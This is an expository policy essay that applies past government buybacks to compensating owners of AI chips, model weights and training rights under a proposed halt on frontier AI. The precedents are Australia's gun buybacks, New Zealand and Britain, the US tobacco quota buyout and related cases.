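# Government buybacks as models for compensating owners of banned AI chips and models

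## What a buyback is and what an AI ban would leave to buy

A buyback is a programme in which a government pays owners to give up an asset or a right so that it is no longer used. Despite the name, the government usually never sold the asset. Governments have bought back guns, fishing boats and farm quotas, mostly after deciding that something people had lawfully bought or built should be removed from use. Buybacks may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers and legislators now want to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems at a given time and the work of training more capable ones. A halt would leave a lot of expensive property without its intended use. No government appears to have run a buyback for AI chips or models, so any account of how one would work has to be inferred from other cases.

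Buybacks take three forms. In a compulsory surrender, keeping the asset after a deadline is an offence, whether or not the owner accepts the money. In a voluntary sale, the owner can refuse the offer and lawfully keep and use the asset as before. In a closure by a set date, the law bans an activity from that date. Owners keep their land, buildings and machines, and any payment covers what they lose by stopping.

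Governments are sometimes legally required to compensate owners. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts decide case by case whether a ban on *using* something counts as taking it. A government may also choose to pay when no court would require it, because it wants owners to come forward, wants less opposition in the legislature, or thinks it unfair for a few people to bear the cost of a change in policy. In practice the motives mix, since a legislature that fears a lawsuit may pay to avoid one. The subject here is payments that governments choose to make, and what a government that wants owners' cooperation could learn from those that have tried them.

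Most of the evidence comes from four programmes. In 1996 Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban most self-loading rifles and shotguns, along with pump-action shotguns, after a mass shooting at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Owners handed in the banned guns for listed prices, and keeping one after the deadline became an offence.

Starting in the 1930s, the United States limited tobacco growing through quotas, which gave holders the right to sell a set quantity at a supported price. Congress ended the quotas in 2004 and paid both the people who held them and the people who grew tobacco under them, whether or not they kept farming.

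Governments in several countries have paid owners to retire fishing vessels or licences where fleets had grown too large for the fish stocks. Owners choose whether to sell. Some schemes use a reverse auction, in which owners state the price they would accept and the government takes the best-value offers.

The Netherlands banned mink farming and gave farmers a long period to wind down, then moved the closing date forward when the coronavirus spread through the farms in 2020. The state used a formula to compensate farmers for their losses, except for a share that Dutch law treats as ordinary business risk.

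Australia's scheme was a compulsory surrender, the fishing schemes are voluntary sales, and the Dutch one was a closure by a set date. The tobacco buyout is most like a closure, except that Congress ended only the quota, and farmers could keep growing tobacco.

### What the published proposals would restrict

Two draft texts describe a halt in enough detail to show what owners would lose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants development halted, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The other text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone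 Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence. The two share much of their wording and nearly all of their numbers.

Both drafts limit training, the process that sets a model's weights (the numbers, stored as files, that make the model work). They measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit for post-training would be 10²³ FLOP. Post-training means further training of a finished model, and includes any training of a model older than the agreement. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand, and runs below 10²² would have no oversight. The drafts differ on who approves the runs that must be reported. Under the agreement, inspectors from both the United States and China must consent in writing before a run starts. Under the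 treaty, a new international agency is taken to have consented if it doesn't respond within thirty days, though it can extend that deadline.

These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by that date, and the number can only have grown since.

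The chip rules measure capacity in H100s, a processor made by the US company Nvidia. Both drafts define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, in one place or networked together, with more capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find and list its covered clusters and move them to declared sites open to inspection. The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

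The largest owners could meet the requirement to bring chips into declared sites without moving them, because a big data centre could itself become a declared site and stay in private hands. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, but their owners would go on using them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. The timetable in an appendix by Scher and colleagues starts with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, reaches those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and then allows about two years to track down the rest. This is difficult to reconcile with the 120-day duty in the main text, and it suggests that small owners would be the hardest to bring in.

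An owner could keep full legal title to a chip and still be unable to use it. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, both drafts require the owner to power them off, and neither sets a time limit. Both also allow restrictions on chip speed or on the bandwidth between chips, which would leave enough capacity to run a model but too little to train one.

Both proposals also restrict research, because developers could otherwise get round a cap on computation by finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their agreement restricts research on stronger general-purpose training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on the design or manufacture of better AI chips, but not work on applications such as drug discovery. The treaty's restrictions are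 broader, and cover anything that makes frontier models cheaper to use and any approach to AI beyond machine learning. The clause on chip design would affect companies that have never trained a frontier model.

None of the treaty's fifteen articles provides for paying owners. The agreement's articles on training, chips and research don't either, but the material around them raises payment twice. A note on legal precedent suggests that the United States might centralise chips through the Takings Clause, in which case it would have to pay owners. An appendix on locating chips proposes "storage and compensation programs", under which payment would be voluntary. Governments could buy chips outright, or offer inducements such as subsidised electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site but keep ownership. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs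 them and uses them secretly.

According to the appendix, these offers would matter mainly for small clusters. Its chart of methods for domestic use rates them very useful for clusters of 16 and 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful at 1,000, and gives them no role at 10,000 or above. That makes sense if the purpose is to find hidden clusters, since very large data centres are hard to hide. But most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so the money would reach many owners and cover only a small part of the hardware. Owners would have some choice about selling a cluster but would still have to report it, because Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary submission alone would give rival governments enough assurance.

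The drafts may include little about payment because their precedents come largely from arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships, which their governments owned. Most AI chips and models belong to companies.

National legislation goes no further on this point. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in the two international drafts. The new department would adjust the figure every year. During the pause,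 nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released. DeepSeek-V3 is well above the ceiling in the international drafts but below the House bill's threshold.

The sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, but no payment to owners. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Bernie Sanders's Senate office includes supervised destruction of any superintelligence but doesn't mention payment. No other national bill or official proposal from late 2026 appears to pair a ban with payment either. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*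 (2026).

Supporters of a ban, including Bernie Sanders's Senate office, argue that companies are building systems humanity cannot fully control and that the public should decide whether they continue. Opponents argue that slowing down would weaken the United States against its competitors, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) adds that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

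### What owners could lose

If a government adopted limits like these and wanted to compensate owners, their losses would fall into four classes, which differ so much that a single method of payment is unlikely to suit them all. In the table, a permitted use is one that would stay lawful under a ban on frontier development.

| Class | Physical? | Can the owner copy it? | Permitted use that remains |
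|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | No | Running existing models, smaller training runs, work unrelated to AI |
| Model weights | No, they are files | Yes | Running the model, limited further training |
| Right to train | No | No | Runs below the ceiling |
| Future business | No | No | Services that use existing models |

Chips are the easiest to buy because they have serial numbers, they take up space, and an inspector can watch someone destroy one. They would also have the most permitted uses left under a ban, so a government might decide that monitoring is enough and buy none. To remove them through a voluntary buyback, it would have to offer owners more than they could still earn by running existing models on them. Some chips would wear out during a halt anyway, since Scher and colleagues put the life of an AI chip at a few years and think a halt might last decades.

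Model weights are hard to buy back because a seller can hand over the file and keep a copy, and it is very hard to prove that no copy exists. For models whose weights have been published, it is too late to try. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from running such models, and their draft aims only to prevent large modifications. Owners would lose fairly little under the two international texts, since they could keep running what they have. The American bill would be harder on a company with a finished but unreleased model, because the pause would stop it from deploying something that was expensive to build. If Reason's reading of the bill is right, models already on sale might be at risk too.

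The right to train AI models would be harder to buy back than a tobacco quota, although both are permissions that the state can withdraw. A quota had a named holder and a stated quantity, so officials knew whom to pay and for how much. Nobody holds a certificate to train an AI model, and a company with no chips is as free to do it as a company with 100,000. A government that wanted to pay for the lost freedom would first have to decide whose freedom was worth money. It could use past training runs as a test, but that would favour the companies that had gone furthest toward what the ban is meant to stop, which might be politically hard to defend.

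Future business is the vaguest class and quite possibly the largest. It includes income from models not yet built and from the next generation of chips, since both drafts restrict design work and set a presumption against sales to countries that have not joined. Scher and colleagues would also allow limits on the total number of AI chips made each year. A loss-of-business payment, which covers trade or income lost because of a ban, would have to be based on a forecast of what these companies would otherwise have earned, and forecasts about this industry have often been too high or too low. The length of the ban also matters. A permanent ban ends the income, but a pause that lasts until a department has finished its rules delays income and may destroy little of it, so compensation for a pause would look more like rent than a purchase price.

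Some of the people who would lose most from a ban own none of these assets. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and acknowledge that experts could lose their jobs. As a model for handling this, they use the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Such a program also pays for cooperation, though it buys no asset.

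## Compulsory surrender at listed prices in Australia's 1996 firearms buyback

The gunman at Port Arthur killed 35 people on 28 April 1996 with military-style self-loading rifles, which chamber each new round automatically and so fire much faster than rifles with a hand-worked bolt. On 10 May, police ministers from the federal government and all eight states and territories agreed to a ten-point plan for controlling firearms. They had discussed most of the same measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without agreeing on any. Alpers and Ghazarian write in *The ‘perfect storm’ of gun control* that Queensland and Tasmania had refused to join a national scheme in 1987.

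Australian states and territories make the laws on owning guns, so each passed its own ban and collected the guns. The federal government, known as the Commonwealth, controls imports, so it stopped imports of the banned types, and it also paid for the buyback. The Commonwealth had first proposed banning self-loading military-style guns, and the ministers added other self-loading rifles and shotguns. Farmers and pest controllers could still get a licence for the less powerful types, such as a small-calibre self-loading rifle with a magazine of ten rounds or fewer.

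The fullest account of how the scheme worked is the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), a performance audit that began while owners were still handing in guns. In most states, an amnesty from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997 let owners surrender banned guns for payment without fear of prosecution.

According to Alpers and Ghazarian, by 1 October 1997 possession of a prohibited weapon carried heavy fines and imprisonment in every state and territory. New South Wales set maximum sentences of 14 years for possession and 20 for sale. Courts may have been much more lenient in practice. In *Australia*, a study written about five years after the scheme, Reuter and Mouzos cite New South Wales figures for the lesser offence of having a gun without a licence. Of 284 people convicted, 11 went to prison and most of the others paid fines averaging A$439.

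To pay for the scheme, the Commonwealth raised the Medicare levy, an income tax surcharge that helps fund public health insurance, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. The tax office expected the increase to bring in about A$490 million, close to the A$500 million the government had budgeted. The average taxpayer paid an extra A$15. The prime minister also promised the states that if the scheme cost more than the levy raised, the Commonwealth would pay two-thirds of the extra compensation. The Attorney-General's Department, which oversaw the scheme, told the auditors that it had no part in estimating how much money was needed.

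### One price list for eight governments

The scheme paid owners from a price schedule, a published list that fixes payment by type, age, condition or quantity. The ministers wanted one national list because the states would be doing the paying. If Victoria had offered more than New South Wales for the same rifle, owners could have driven it across the border. The ministers also resolved that the list should reflect each gun's value in March 1996, before the massacre and the ban. This made March 1996 the scheme's reference date, the date on which a government measures prices or holdings so that later purchases earn nothing extra. Without a reference date, the list would have had to use prices that the ban had already changed.

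A working group drew up the price list, with members from the federal office that coordinated the scheme, the Australian Valuation Office, the federal police, the Western Australian police and a commercial firearms importer. They collected advertised prices from every firearms magazine then on sale in Australia. For new guns they used the retail prices that importers and wholesalers recommended, and they asked leading retailers for advice. An advertised price is what a seller hopes to get, so the method probably favoured owners a little.

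The first version of the price list covered about 340 new and used weapons and came out in August 1996, which was late for some jurisdictions. The Australian Capital Territory, which includes Canberra, had passed its ban on 17 May. By the time the list appeared, its police were storing about 1,000 newly banned guns that had no approved price.

The price list left out many gun models. State officials suggested adding about 200, but the Commonwealth had not set up a clear procedure for doing so, and the Australian National Audit Office thought that owners of similar guns might have received different amounts as a result. The states could get an independent valuation for weapons worth more than A$2,500 or when an owner disagreed with the price. The problems with the list seem to have been small. Victoria's auditor-general found that the state had departed from the list on two models and had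 overpaid by A$12,000 at most.

The best evidence of what owners thought comes from a survey of members in the Sporting Shooters' Association's magazine. About two-thirds of those who expressed an opinion were satisfied with the payment. The figure is weak because only about 8,000 of 70,000 members replied, although dissatisfied owners had at least as much reason to reply as anyone else.

Dealers needed different treatment because they held guns as stock, and the Commonwealth wanted those guns off the shelves before the list was ready. The states paid dealers the published retail price as of 1 March 1996 for any banned stock they could document holding when the scheme began. This was generous because dealers received the full retail margin without finding a customer. They could also claim separately for loss of business.

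### What the scheme cost

The states took in about 640,000 firearms and paid owners about A$304 million, an average of A$475 per gun. The Commonwealth gave the states another A$57 million to set up and run the scheme, or about A$89 per gun. These administrative costs were about 16% of the combined A$361 million, or about 17% with the A$4 million that the Commonwealth allocated to national publicity.

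The A$57 million is only a rough measure of the cost of running a buyback. It included computers and photographic equipment for a new national licensing system, which the states had agreed to build anyway, and left out the wages of existing police. In the Australian Capital Territory, for example, the units responsible for firearms already cost A$1.2 million a year, and the scheme added about A$409,000.

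Later counts are somewhat higher. Reuter and Mouzos give state figures from 2001 that add up to 659,940 firearms and about A$325 million, or A$492 per gun. (The total printed in their table is A$359.6 million, which doesn't match the sum of its rows.) Average payments ranged from about A$364 in Western Australia to A$568 in Tasmania. The states used the same price list, so the averages most likely differed because owners handed in different kinds of gun. Anyone who uses the Australian average to budget for another scheme is therefore assuming the same mix of guns.

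### Payments for weapons that were already illegal

The 1996 law that released the Commonwealth's money covered self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns. Soon after the scheme opened, people began to bring in weapons that had been illegal for years, including machine guns, grenade launchers and cannon. The planners hadn't expected this, although the government of the Australian Capital Territory had warned them in June 1996, when it asked for the guidelines to make clear whether payment depended on the owner having held the gun legally, but nobody changed the text.

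The states asked the Office of Law Enforcement Coordination, the federal office in charge, what to do. In November 1996 it told New South Wales and Tasmania in writing that the Commonwealth would reimburse them for all prohibited firearms, and it later told other states the same orally. The office had not checked the law or consulted the attorney-general's office. Senior officials in the Attorney-General's Department kept approving advances to the states without knowing what some of the money was for.

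Machine guns, mortars, rocket launchers and anti-tank weapons had no listed prices, so each state decided for itself what to pay for. Victoria and Tasmania together paid about A$3.5 million for machine guns and parts but refused to pay for mortars or rocket launchers. Queensland spent nearly A$2.7 million on weapons including machine guns, rocket launchers and anti-tank weapons. South Australia and Western Australia paid nothing for weapons that were already illegal, though some owners there handed them in anyway.

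In the best-known case, the Northern Territory bought a batch of Second World War Hispano aircraft cannon. The Australian National Audit Office describes the purchase both as 22 cannon for A$460,000 and as 23 for about A$440,000. Either way, the territory paid around A$20,000 each, while Queensland had paid about A$2,500 for the same weapon. Officials had discussed Queensland's payments at a meeting in late March 1997, but nobody from the Northern Territory attended and the auditors found no minutes. In April the territory faxed the federal office about its purchase, and the office mislaid the fax. The auditors thought better communication might have saved more than A$200,000.

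Press reports about the cannon led the federal office to ask for legal advice in June 1997, and the lawyers confirmed that the law didn't cover cannon or most machine guns. The office withdrew its earlier promise. Parliament then had to pass a second law so that the Commonwealth could reimburse the states, which it did on 2 October 1997, two days after the scheme ended.

Under the guidelines, the states paid dealers the selling price of 1 March 1996 for spare parts, with no limit on quantity. One Tasmanian dealer claimed for five tonnes of machine-gun parts, and the state paid about A$2 million, or A$400 a kilogram, for stock that might have taken decades to sell. The Commonwealth and the states then agreed to pay in full only for "commercial quantities" and to treat the rest as scrap. The department couldn't tell the auditors how much the states had spent on bulk parts in total.

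The auditors put the total paid for weapons and parts outside the 1996 law at A$7.5 million or more, about 2.5% of all compensation. Victoria's Department of Justice said its payments were in the public interest. That was a reasonable defence, because a machine gun in private hands is more worrying than a farmer's small-calibre rifle, but the payments also rewarded people who had broken the law for years. The auditors noted that the government could have extended the amnesty to these weapons without paying for them, as South Australia and Western Australia did. It is impossible to say which approach brought in more of these weapons, because the Commonwealth didn't require the states to count surrendered weapons by type.

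Problems with dealers' claims for lost business drew less attention. The July 1996 guidelines gave only broad principles for valuing these claims, and neither dealers nor state officials knew how to apply them. An accounting firm working for Victoria devised a two-tier formula, which the ministers adopted on 16 July 1997, ten weeks before the scheme closed. By the end, dealers had lodged 480 claims and the states had settled hardly any. The auditors found no sign that the department had estimated what these claims might cost. Reuter and Mouzos later put the total for dealers at A$50 million, citing the audit, but according to the audit the total was still unknown.

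### How many of the banned guns came in

Some states had no system for licensing owners or registering guns before 1996, so nobody knew how many banned guns existed. The states' estimates, which varied in quality, added up to about 1.5 million. If that was right, the buyback collected about 43% of them. A telephone survey in July 1996 found that at least 467,000 people owned a banned weapon, but this is a count of owners, many of whom had more than one gun.

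A later survey, in mid-1997, suggests higher compliance. It estimated that about 650,000 people had owned a banned gun when the scheme began and that about 170,000 still did, of whom 84% expected to hand theirs in. At that point the states had collected about 450,000 guns, and another 190,000 arrived before the deadline. The survey is weak evidence that nearly everyone complied, because respondents had to admit to a stranger that they had a gun they could soon be prosecuted for keeping. Reuter and Mouzos warn that such answers are especially doubtful at a time when the public disapproved so strongly.

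Estimates of compliance range from 40% to 80%, depending on the assumed number of banned guns. Police in Tasmania thought that owners there had surrendered 90% of them. In New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger, the share may have been only half.

The strongest evidence on compliance comes from places that already had a gun register. The Australian Capital Territory's register listed about 3,800 newly banned guns, and by the end all but 144 were accounted for, a compliance rate of about 96%. Police there collected 5,380 guns in all, which suggests that well over 1,000 had never been registered. Victoria's register listed 220,000 banned guns. Owners handed in about 210,000, but a fifth of those were unregistered, and Reuter and Mouzos put the success rate for registered guns at about 70%. Some of the registered guns not handed in may have belonged to farmers who were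 entitled to keep them.

Britain offers a useful comparison because it had long required a certificate for handguns. After a man killed 16 children and a teacher at Dunblane in Scotland in 1996, Parliament banned handguns and paid owners to give them up. Officials used the certificates to estimate that there were about 200,000 legal handguns, and owners surrendered 162,353. Jim Leitzel explains in a comment published with Reuter and Mouzos's chapter that police still believed almost every licensed owner had complied. Some people had certificates for guns they never bought, others had sold or scrapped theirs, and clerks had entered some rifles as handguns. A register makes a shortfall easier to investigate, but it can contain errors.

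The Commonwealth never set a target for the number of guns it hoped to collect. The department told the Australian National Audit Office that its survey data were too unreliable to set one. The auditors replied that a properly designed survey could have produced a better estimate, and that without a target it was hard to judge whether the scheme had worked. The department considered the scheme an outstanding success because there were almost 650,000 fewer firearms in the community. Both views can be right, since that is a very large number of guns whatever the total was, but it doesn't show how many remained.

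Some guns also escaped the ban through a gap in Queensland's law, which at first allowed owners to take "inoperable" firearms off the register. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these inoperable guns, and people reassembled them in other states, where no record of them existed. Queensland then changed the law.

Officials checked the destruction of surrendered guns more carefully in some places than in others. In Tasmania, the state auditor-general's staff compared each gun with its receipt, locked it in a container that nobody else could open, and watched the destruction. In the Australian Capital Territory, federal auditors examined about 3,350 records after an anonymous allegation that police had resold a surrendered weapon. In 76 cases the paperwork didn't clearly show that the gun had gone for disposal, but the auditors eventually accounted for every one and found no fraud. As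 of mid-1997, the Commonwealth hadn't settled how the states would prove, for the country as a whole, that their payments matched the guns they had destroyed.

### Whether the scheme removed the dangerous guns

Criminals had seldom used the types of gun that Australia banned. In a chapter subtitled "A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns", Reuter and Mouzos calculate that even if the ban had prevented half of all killings with rifles and shotguns, the total homicide rate would have fallen by only about 5%. Only Victoria recorded the types of gun it collected. Nearly half were small-calibre rifles, known in Australia as pea rifles, and almost all the others were shotguns. Handguns, which the states already controlled tightly, accounted for less than a sixth of gun homicides in 1992–93 and half in 2000–01.

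Low risk here means low risk of use in ordinary crime. The ministers had chosen these guns because mass killers used them, and on that measure the record is much better. Reuter and Mouzos count at least one mass shooting in four of the six years before the year of Port Arthur and none in the five years after it. Anne Morrison Piehl argues in another comment on the chapter that this could easily be luck, but her calculation is wrong. She assumes a two-in-three chance of a mass shooting in any year and puts the chance of five years without one at 13.5%, which is actually the chance of a shooting in every one of the five years. The chance of none is about 0.4%, so her own assumption makes luck an unlikely explanation. Still, the six years before Port Arthur may have been unusually bad and so a poor guide to the normal rate.

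Alpers and Ghazarian count 14 mass shootings, with 117 deaths, in the 15 years before the reform and no mass public shooting in the 20 years after it. Their definition requires at least five victims and excludes most family killings. Researchers disagree about the effect on gun deaths overall. One study they cite attributes a fall of almost 80% in firearm suicides to the buyback, while another finds no large effect on either suicide or homicide. A third, with data up to 2013, found that deaths by other means had fallen even faster, and concluded that nobody could tell how much of the change was due to the reform.

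No one can separate the buyback's effects from those of the rest of the package, because the states introduced licensing, registration and storage rules at about the same time. Payment may have mattered mostly because it made the ban acceptable. Leitzel points out that a buyback can be worthwhile for that reason even if it prevents no more deaths than the ban alone would.

The scheme also didn't stop people from buying other guns. Reuter and Mouzos estimate that it cut the number of firearms in Australia by about a fifth, from 3.2 million to 2.5 million. More than half of households with guns had at least two, so the share of households with a gun hardly changed. By 2025 the country had a record 4.1 million firearms, according to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026).

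### New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. Police ran a compulsory surrender that ended that December, and they adjusted prices for condition more precisely than Australia had. Each model had a base price, and police paid owners 95% of it for a new or nearly new gun, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition.

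New Zealand had no register of most rifles and shotguns, so the police also had to guess how many firearms were banned. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Costs and funding of the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme*, they started with about 15,000 military-style semi-automatics on record, then added up to 20% of an estimated 760,000 rifles and 2% of an estimated 380,000 shotguns. They assumed that owners would hand in everything, which gave a ceiling of about 175,000 firearms. Other estimates ran from 50,000 to 240,000. Owners handed in about 61,000, which is more than the lowest estimate and about a quarter of the highest.

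The government set aside NZ$150 million for compensation. In February 2020 the police expected to spend about NZ$120 million, including payments for parts and fees to the dealers who collected guns. So about 80% of the budget went on a number of firearms close to the bottom of the range, which suggests the average payment was higher than the police had planned.

The New Zealand police estimated that running their buyback would cost NZ$18 million, but the figure rose to as much as NZ$35 million. They had hurriedly calculated the first figure by scaling down the cost of the Australian scheme according to population and adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. By the end of 2019 they had spent NZ$9.4 million on computing and NZ$7.5 million on consultants and other professional services. Together these made up about two-thirds of running costs so far, and such costs don't shrink much when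 the population is smaller. Even the higher figure leaves out the time of ordinary officers who staffed collection events, because the police didn't record it.

| Scheme | Firearms | Paid to owners | Running costs | Average payment | Running costs as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | about 640,000 | A$304 million | A$57 million | A$475 | 16% |
| Britain, 1997–98 | about 162,000 | £90 million | £8 million | £555 | 8% |
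| New Zealand, 2019 | about 61,000 | NZ$120 million (forecast) | up to NZ$35 million | NZ$1,970 | up to 23% |

The British and New Zealand payments cover ammunition or parts as well as guns, so the averages overstate the typical payment for a gun. Part of the gap between Britain and New Zealand may also be due to differences in what each government counted as a running cost.

In May 2020, long before it was ready to pay owners, Canada's federal government banned about 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms. It declared an amnesty for existing owners, which it extended several times. It bought guns from businesses first and opened the programme to individual owners across the country only in early 2026. In the meantime, most owners had to keep guns they could not use or sell, much like a company that inspectors had ordered to power off its chips.

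### Australia's buyback after the Bondi attack

On 14 December 2025 gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police believe a father and son, who had obtained their guns legally, carried out the attack. In January 2026 the federal parliament passed laws for a new national buyback, but this time the states didn't act together. As of 1 December 2026 only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The others had set up their own schemes or ruled one out.

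Money was part of the reason. In 1996 the Commonwealth paid the whole cost of running the scheme and reimbursed the compensation. Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Commonwealth agreed to cover 75% of the Australian Capital Territory's running costs and compensation, plus all the costs of destroying the guns. It also reports that the territory joined only after long negotiations over funding.

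The rules in New South Wales also differ from those of 1996. The state has moved some guns, such as straight-pull rifles and pump-action firearms, into a more restricted category, but most of the scheme limits how many guns one person may own. Blewitt's *Condobolin Police Station to join NSW gun buyback scheme* gives the limit as four for recreational hunters and generally ten for farmers and sport shooters. The buyback runs for 12 months from 2 November 2026. Owners receive a fixed A$450 to A$1,000 for most guns, and from early 2027 the state will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones. Xinhua's *Australia's NSW to launch gun buyback scheme after Bondi Beach attack* (2026) puts the number of guns affected at up to 274,000.

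In the first month owners surrendered 1,949 firearms and applied to hand in another 8,946, together about 4% of the maximum. It is too early to call this a failure, because only six police stations were taking guns and all were fully booked. Another 34 stations were due to start in December.

Owners also have good reasons to wait. The limits already apply to anyone buying a gun, but the state hadn't finished the rules for people who already own too many, so it couldn't yet require them to surrender any, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*. The opposition has promised to abolish the limits for farmers and sport shooters if it wins the next election. Anyone with an expensive rifle would also do better to keep it until the higher payments begin. Owners expect a legal duty to surrender guns but can't be sure it will come, so for now the scheme is closer to a voluntary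 sale than a compulsory surrender.

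## A fixed payment for a lost production right in the 2004 US tobacco buyout

The buyout paid owners of tobacco quota for a right that existed only in government records, so they had nothing to hand in. From the 1930s, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) decided each year how many pounds of tobacco the country's farmers could sell and divided the total among farms with a history of growing it. Each farm's share was its quota. Without quota, a farmer could not sell most types of tobacco.

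The system also guaranteed growers a minimum price. When no buyer at auction would pay more than the support price, a growers' cooperative bought the leaf at that price with a government loan and tried to sell it later. In 2004 the support price was $1.69 a pound for flue-cured tobacco and $1.87 for burley, the two cigarette tobaccos that made up about 90% of the American crop. The guarantee depended on the quotas, because the government could keep the price up only by limiting supply.

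### Why quota was worth money

Support prices were higher than the cost of growing tobacco, so farmers would pay for the right to sell an extra pound. Farmers who wanted to grow more than their quota allowed rented someone else's. In flue-cured areas, they did this by renting the land the quota was attached to. The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* puts the average rent in 2003 at 63 cents a pound for flue-cured and 57 cents for burley, around a third of the tobacco's sale price.

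Most of the people collecting this rent didn't grow tobacco. Some had retired and kept their quota, and others had inherited it. *The Post-Buyout Experience*, a USDA study by Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009), reports that growers rented more than half of all burley quota and about two-thirds of flue-cured quota.

Owners could also sell quota, though only to active growers and usually only within the same county. In Kentucky in 2001, a pound of quota rented for 62 cents a year and sold for an average of $2.58. A buyer would recover the price in a little over four years of rent, which is cheap for a right that had existed for more than sixty years. The Congressional Research Service calculated that, at 5% interest, the price made sense only if buyers expected the rent to last about five years. Buyers evidently thought the government would keep cutting quotas or abolish them.

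Buyers had good reason to think so, because USDA set the national quota to match expected demand at the supported price, and demand was falling. Foreign leaf was cheaper and improving in quality, so its share of the tobacco in American-made cigarettes rose from 38% in 1995 to nearly 60% in 2004. The combined basic quota for flue-cured and burley tobacco fell from 1,678 million pounds in 1997 to 773 million in 2004.

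The quota cuts shrank production and made it more expensive. Growers still had barns and machinery to pay for, so they bid up the rent on the remaining quota. Higher costs made American leaf harder to sell, and weaker demand led to further cuts. Capehart (2005), in *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*, calls this a downward spiral.

Outside money may have kept the quota program going longer. Congress gave growers and owners $860 million in emergency payments. Cigarette manufacturers had also agreed to pay them $5.15 billion over 12 years under Phase II, an arrangement that followed the companies' 1998 legal settlement with the states. The government took over the unsold part of the 1999 crop, at a cost of about $625 million, and eventually buried it in landfills.

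### How the buyout got through Congress

By the early 2000s several groups wanted to end the quotas. Owners wanted compensation while they still had something to sell, and growers who rented quotas wanted to stop paying rent. A presidential commission endorsed a buyout in May 2001. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, offered to help pay for one and was the only major manufacturer known to support it. The company stood to gain from cheaper leaf, but it made its offer conditional on a new law letting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco products. Health groups also wanted FDA regulation, which made them unusual allies of the buyout.

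Both chambers attached a buyout to an unrelated tax bill. The House version offered quota owners $7 a pound and growers $3, paid by the Treasury. The Senate version offered $8 and $4, paid by tobacco companies, and included FDA regulation. The final law used the House's prices, charged the tobacco companies as the Senate had proposed, and left out FDA regulation. Philip Morris, which had helped make a buyout possible, had to pay for it without getting the regulation it had asked for. The president signed the law on 22 October 2004.

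The price therefore came out of political bargaining. In Australia, by contrast, officials had built their price list from advertisements and dealers' advice.

### The payment formula

The U.S. Congress's *Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004* ended quotas and price support for all crops from 2005 onwards and set two rates of payment:

- Quota owners received $7 for each pound of their 2002 *basic* quota, which was the farm's share of the national total.
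- Active producers received up to $3 for each pound of their 2002 *effective* quota, which was the amount the farm could actually sell that year, after adjustments for leases and for any shortfall or excess in the previous year.

USDA paid both in ten equal annual instalments from 2005 to 2014, without interest. Someone who owned quota and grew tobacco on it received both payments, for a total of $10 a pound. The rates were the same for every type of tobacco and every county, although rents and sale prices had varied by type and county.

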